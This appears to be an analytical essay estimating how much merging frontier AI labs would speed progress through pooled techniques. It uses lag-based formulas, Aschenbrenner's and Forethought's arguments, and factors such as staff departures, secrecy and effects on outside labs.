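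| Lag L, with m = 0.5 | Months of progress gained | Gain at G = 3 | Gain at G = 6 | Gain at G = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 4 months | 2 | 1.2x | 1.3x | 1.8x |
| 8 months | 4 | 1.4x | 1.8x | 3.1x |
| 12 months | 6 | 1.7x | 2.4x | 5.5x |

A four-month lag is close to the measured gap between open-weight and closed models, but a lag of about a year, counted from first use, fits GPT-3 and reasoning models better. The last column shows the case where AI systems have sped up research to a thirtyfold gain a year.

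A merger would help followers more than leaders. With a four-month lag at G = 3, a leader that had 80% of the combined secrets would gain about 1.08x, and a follower that had 20% would gain about 1.34x. A leader therefore has less reason to agree to a merger, unless it expects to get the others' chips.

Three labs with equal compute would together have three times as much as each has alone. At G = 3, new techniques take a year to deliver a threefold gain and two months to deliver the 1.2x. By the regression of Mertens and colleagues, a 1.2x gain would lift a model from 50% to about 52% on their benchmark, and a threefold gain would lift it to about 59%. Even the 1.7x from a one-year lag would lift it only to about 55%.

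### What the lag model misses

The model treats progress as a smooth curve, but labs make their biggest secret discoveries at irregular intervals. A merger in January 2024 would have given OpenAI's partners the method behind o1 eight months before its release. A merger in January 2025 would have given them nothing comparable, because by then DeepSeek had published a recipe for a similar model. The formula can describe the average merger, but not one in which a partner happens to hold a big secret.

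A merged lab also needs time to use what it learns. If testing its partners' techniques and training a first joint model takes six months, and techniques normally spread between rivals in four, each partner would have had the techniques it learned on the day of the merger by then even without merging. The gain comes from continued sharing, which keeps the merged lab about two months ahead of where its best member would have been. That lead doesn't grow each year unless the lab's research also gets faster.

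Whether merging the labs would speed up research depends on what limits that research. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* describes interviews that asked AI researchers to imagine each employee of an AI company becoming 30 copies who thought 30 times as fast. The researchers thought that even with 900 times as much mental work, the compute needed for experiments would probably hold progress back, though the extra thinking could get much more out of the same chips through better experiments and priorities. If compute is the main limit, combining three research staffs will speed up research less than combining the labs' chips.

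### Who thinks the secrets are large

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that secrets are decisive in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they protected their methods, an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. He thought people underrated this advantage because the labs had published everything until recently. He also thought labs could keep secrets if they tried, because probably only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of a given breakthrough, and quantitative trading firms protect methods that an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation.

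His figures describe a lead over China, not the gain from merging American labs. He assumed that compute efficiency improves by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2x, with further gains from other improvements. At 3.2x a year, a tenfold advantage requires a two-year lead and a hundredfold advantage requires four years. For a merger with m = 0.5 to bring a tenfold gain, the lag would have to be four years, far longer than any measured so far.

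Aschenbrenner also wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets and that staff talked about them at parties. If so, American labs were leaking to one another as well as to China, and a merger would have had little left to pool. Labs would gain much from pooling their secrets only if they had first become good at keeping them. But he predicted that the leading labs would pull away from one another and from open models. By Epoch AI's main measure, the gap to open-weight models has since grown from three months to four, which is the direction he predicted but still far short of a gap of years.

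*A small observation about the AI arms race* argues that if the top labs stop publishing and keep their secrets well, their combined insights might train a significantly more capable model than any one lab's insights could. Labs that decided to cooperate shortly before reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, could then see a sudden jump in capability. The lag model supports this. With a two-year lag, m = 0.5 and G = 3, pooling gives 3x, as much as combining three compute budgets. But the frontier labs only partly meet the condition of secrecy. They publish far less than they used to, but their researchers still change employers.

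Buck thinks the labs have few important secrets, and suspects they have fewer now than when OpenAI was working on o1. But if he is also right that the labs have rarely had the same secrets, each secret belongs to one lab, so m would be high even though the total was small.

Epoch AI concludes that compute dominates by comparing rich labs with labs that have a tenth of their compute. If both learn the same trick, the tenfold gap in compute remains. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are much closer to one another in compute, so the argument doesn't show that technique is unimportant between them. It does support the comparison of 1.2x with 3x. Mertens and colleagues similarly conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute. They add that if compute grows more slowly, progress will have to rely more on techniques, and pooling them would then matter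 more.

### Does anyone count the know-how?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) discusses the effects of a merger in detail but does not consider the effect of pooling techniques. The only speed-up it counts comes from combining compute. It weighs this against more bureaucracy, less innovation, and possible Chinese attempts to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, and judges the overall effect on speed to be unclear. Forethought also thinks a single project is probably a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate power.

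Leaving out the know-how probably doesn't change this conclusion much, since 1.2x is small compared with a threefold gain in compute. But it hides a difference between a government merging all the projects and shutting down all but the leading one. Davidson and Hadshar's definition of centralisation in their Forethought piece covers both. In a shutdown, know-how from the labs that were shut down would reach the surviving project only through the people it hired and any documents the government handed over.

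Davidson and Hadshar also suggest limiting a single project to pre-training and safety testing. Several private companies would then adapt its models and compete to sell them. This design would pool what the labs know about architectures, optimisers and long training runs, but each company would keep its own post-training methods, including much of what makes reasoning models work. Since the most valuable secret of recent years was a post-training method, such a project might miss the most valuable know-how.

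A reader of their post thought that management would matter more than resources. A lab's speed depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to promote and how teams share what they know, and a badly run organisation with ten times the budget might make less progress. When several labs compete, the best-managed one can set the pace, but a single project would depend on its own managers. The reader therefore expected consolidation to slow AI down. One of the two writers tentatively agreed, but hadn't worked out how much more compute a central project would have.

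### What could make the gain larger

The best reason to expect a larger gain than the formula gives is that the two teams would work side by side. Papers, leaks and interviews mostly spread ideas, while skill spreads when people work together, as the British laser builders found. In a merged lab, an engineer who has stabilised a very large reinforcement learning run could sit beside one who hasn't. Between separate labs, that skill may spread much more slowly than ideas do. If ideas take four months to spread and skill takes two years, and skill accounts for a quarter of progress, the average lag is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 24 = 9 months. At G = 3 and m = 0.5, the gain would rise from 1.2x to about 1.5x.

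Pooling the results of failed experiments would also save compute for as long as the merged lab kept running new ones. If three labs spend equal amounts on experiments, and 30% of each lab's spending goes on tests that the other two also run, a merged lab could run those tests once and save 20% of the total. That would be enough to run a quarter more distinct experiments on the same chips. Epoch AI says research costs are the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable, so the savings would matter to the owners too.

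Small techniques could also add up. Three labs may each use dozens of tricks that the others consider too small to test. If the merged lab got ten that each gave 1.05x and didn't overlap, it would gain about 1.6x, which is more than the lag model predicts for most lags. However, tricks that worked separately may not work together, and the merged lab would still have to test the combination at scale.

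### What could shrink it

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that some know-how is specific to a lab's own equipment, such as how to divide a model among chips and which number formats to use. Google trains its models on chips of its own design, while other labs rely more on Nvidia's. After a merger, Google's engineers could explain how they keep their chips busy, but much of this would be useless on different hardware. The merged lab would also have to connect, translate or throw away the labs' separate code.

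Training a single model on all the labs' chips would also be hard because they are of several kinds and in different places, so a merged lab might have to keep using them for separate runs. It could run more experiments, but its compute gain for any one model could be well below 3x.

Researchers who joined a lab for its culture or its shares may also leave rather than work for their former rivals or the government, taking their skills with them. If departures and reorganisation slowed research by 10%, the merged lab would lose 1.2 months of progress a year, which would cancel a two-month gain in 20 months. A 20% slowdown would cancel it in ten.

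Secrecy under government control could slow a merged project as much. Aschenbrenner argued that the country should accept a 10% slowdown if the alternative was losing all its secrets to China. That may be right for a race between countries, but a merged project slowed by 10% would still lose its gain from pooling in less than two years. Strict security would also reduce that gain. If compartments kept half of the partners' techniques from the people who could use them, m would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and with a four-month lag the gain would fall from 1.2x to 1.1x. Teams inside a project at the highest security levels might learn less from one another than the separate labs do now.

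Less competition could also mean fewer ideas. Suppose three labs try different routes to a breakthrough, and each has a 30% chance of finding it within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 66%, and the others can then follow. If a merged lab put everyone on one route, that route would need a 66% chance of success to match this. The merged lab could keep three independent teams, but it would then save less by avoiding duplicate work.

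Readers who replied to Davidson and Hadshar disagreed about whether centralisation had slowed nuclear fusion research. One said that many small projects learned quickly in the 1960s, and that progress then became very slow because supporters of ever larger tokamaks, a type of reactor, won the competition for public money. Another thought fusion stalled for lack of better materials and electronics, and that centralisation was a result of slow progress, not its cause. The history doesn't settle which was right, but it shows a danger for AI. If a single funder backs the wrong design, nobody else has the money to show that another one works.

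### What a merger would do to the channels

The estimates so far assume a fixed flow of know-how from outside. A government project would reduce that flow. Staff with security clearances could still read every public paper and examine every open-weight model, but they could say little in return, so researchers at other companies would have less reason to confide in them. Vetting new staff would exclude or delay many foreign researchers. Aschenbrenner expected the project's employees to have much less freedom to leave, so fewer would go to a start-up and later come back with what they had learned there.

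If the merger included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three would also stop learning from one another's releases and prompting one another to try things. Colleagues inside one organisation can tell each other that something works, but managers may find a team's claim less convincing than a competitor's product that customers are already buying, such as o1.

Cutting off outsiders could widen the merged labs' lead more than pooling their secrets would improve their own models. Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs, which would be outside the merger, now learn from the leading labs' products, staff and outputs. If the merged project kept its best models to itself and stopped its people from leaving, these companies' lag might grow from four months to a year. At G = 3, the project's lead in technique over them would grow from about 1.4x to 3x.

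Merging the labs would also make theft more rewarding, because a spy in the merged project might learn every lab's techniques instead of just one's. The project would not necessarily have fewer people to watch, either. Davidson and Hadshar imagine a government turning three labs with 100 employees each into a project with 1,000, spending heavily because it wants to beat China. More staff would mean more people who could leak or steal secrets, unless the project was compartmentalized so that most of them had no access.

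China might also respond by merging its own labs, as Davidson and Hadshar point out. If the Chinese government then stopped those labs from publishing, the American project would lose a source of techniques, such as latent attention, that its members can now use without merging.
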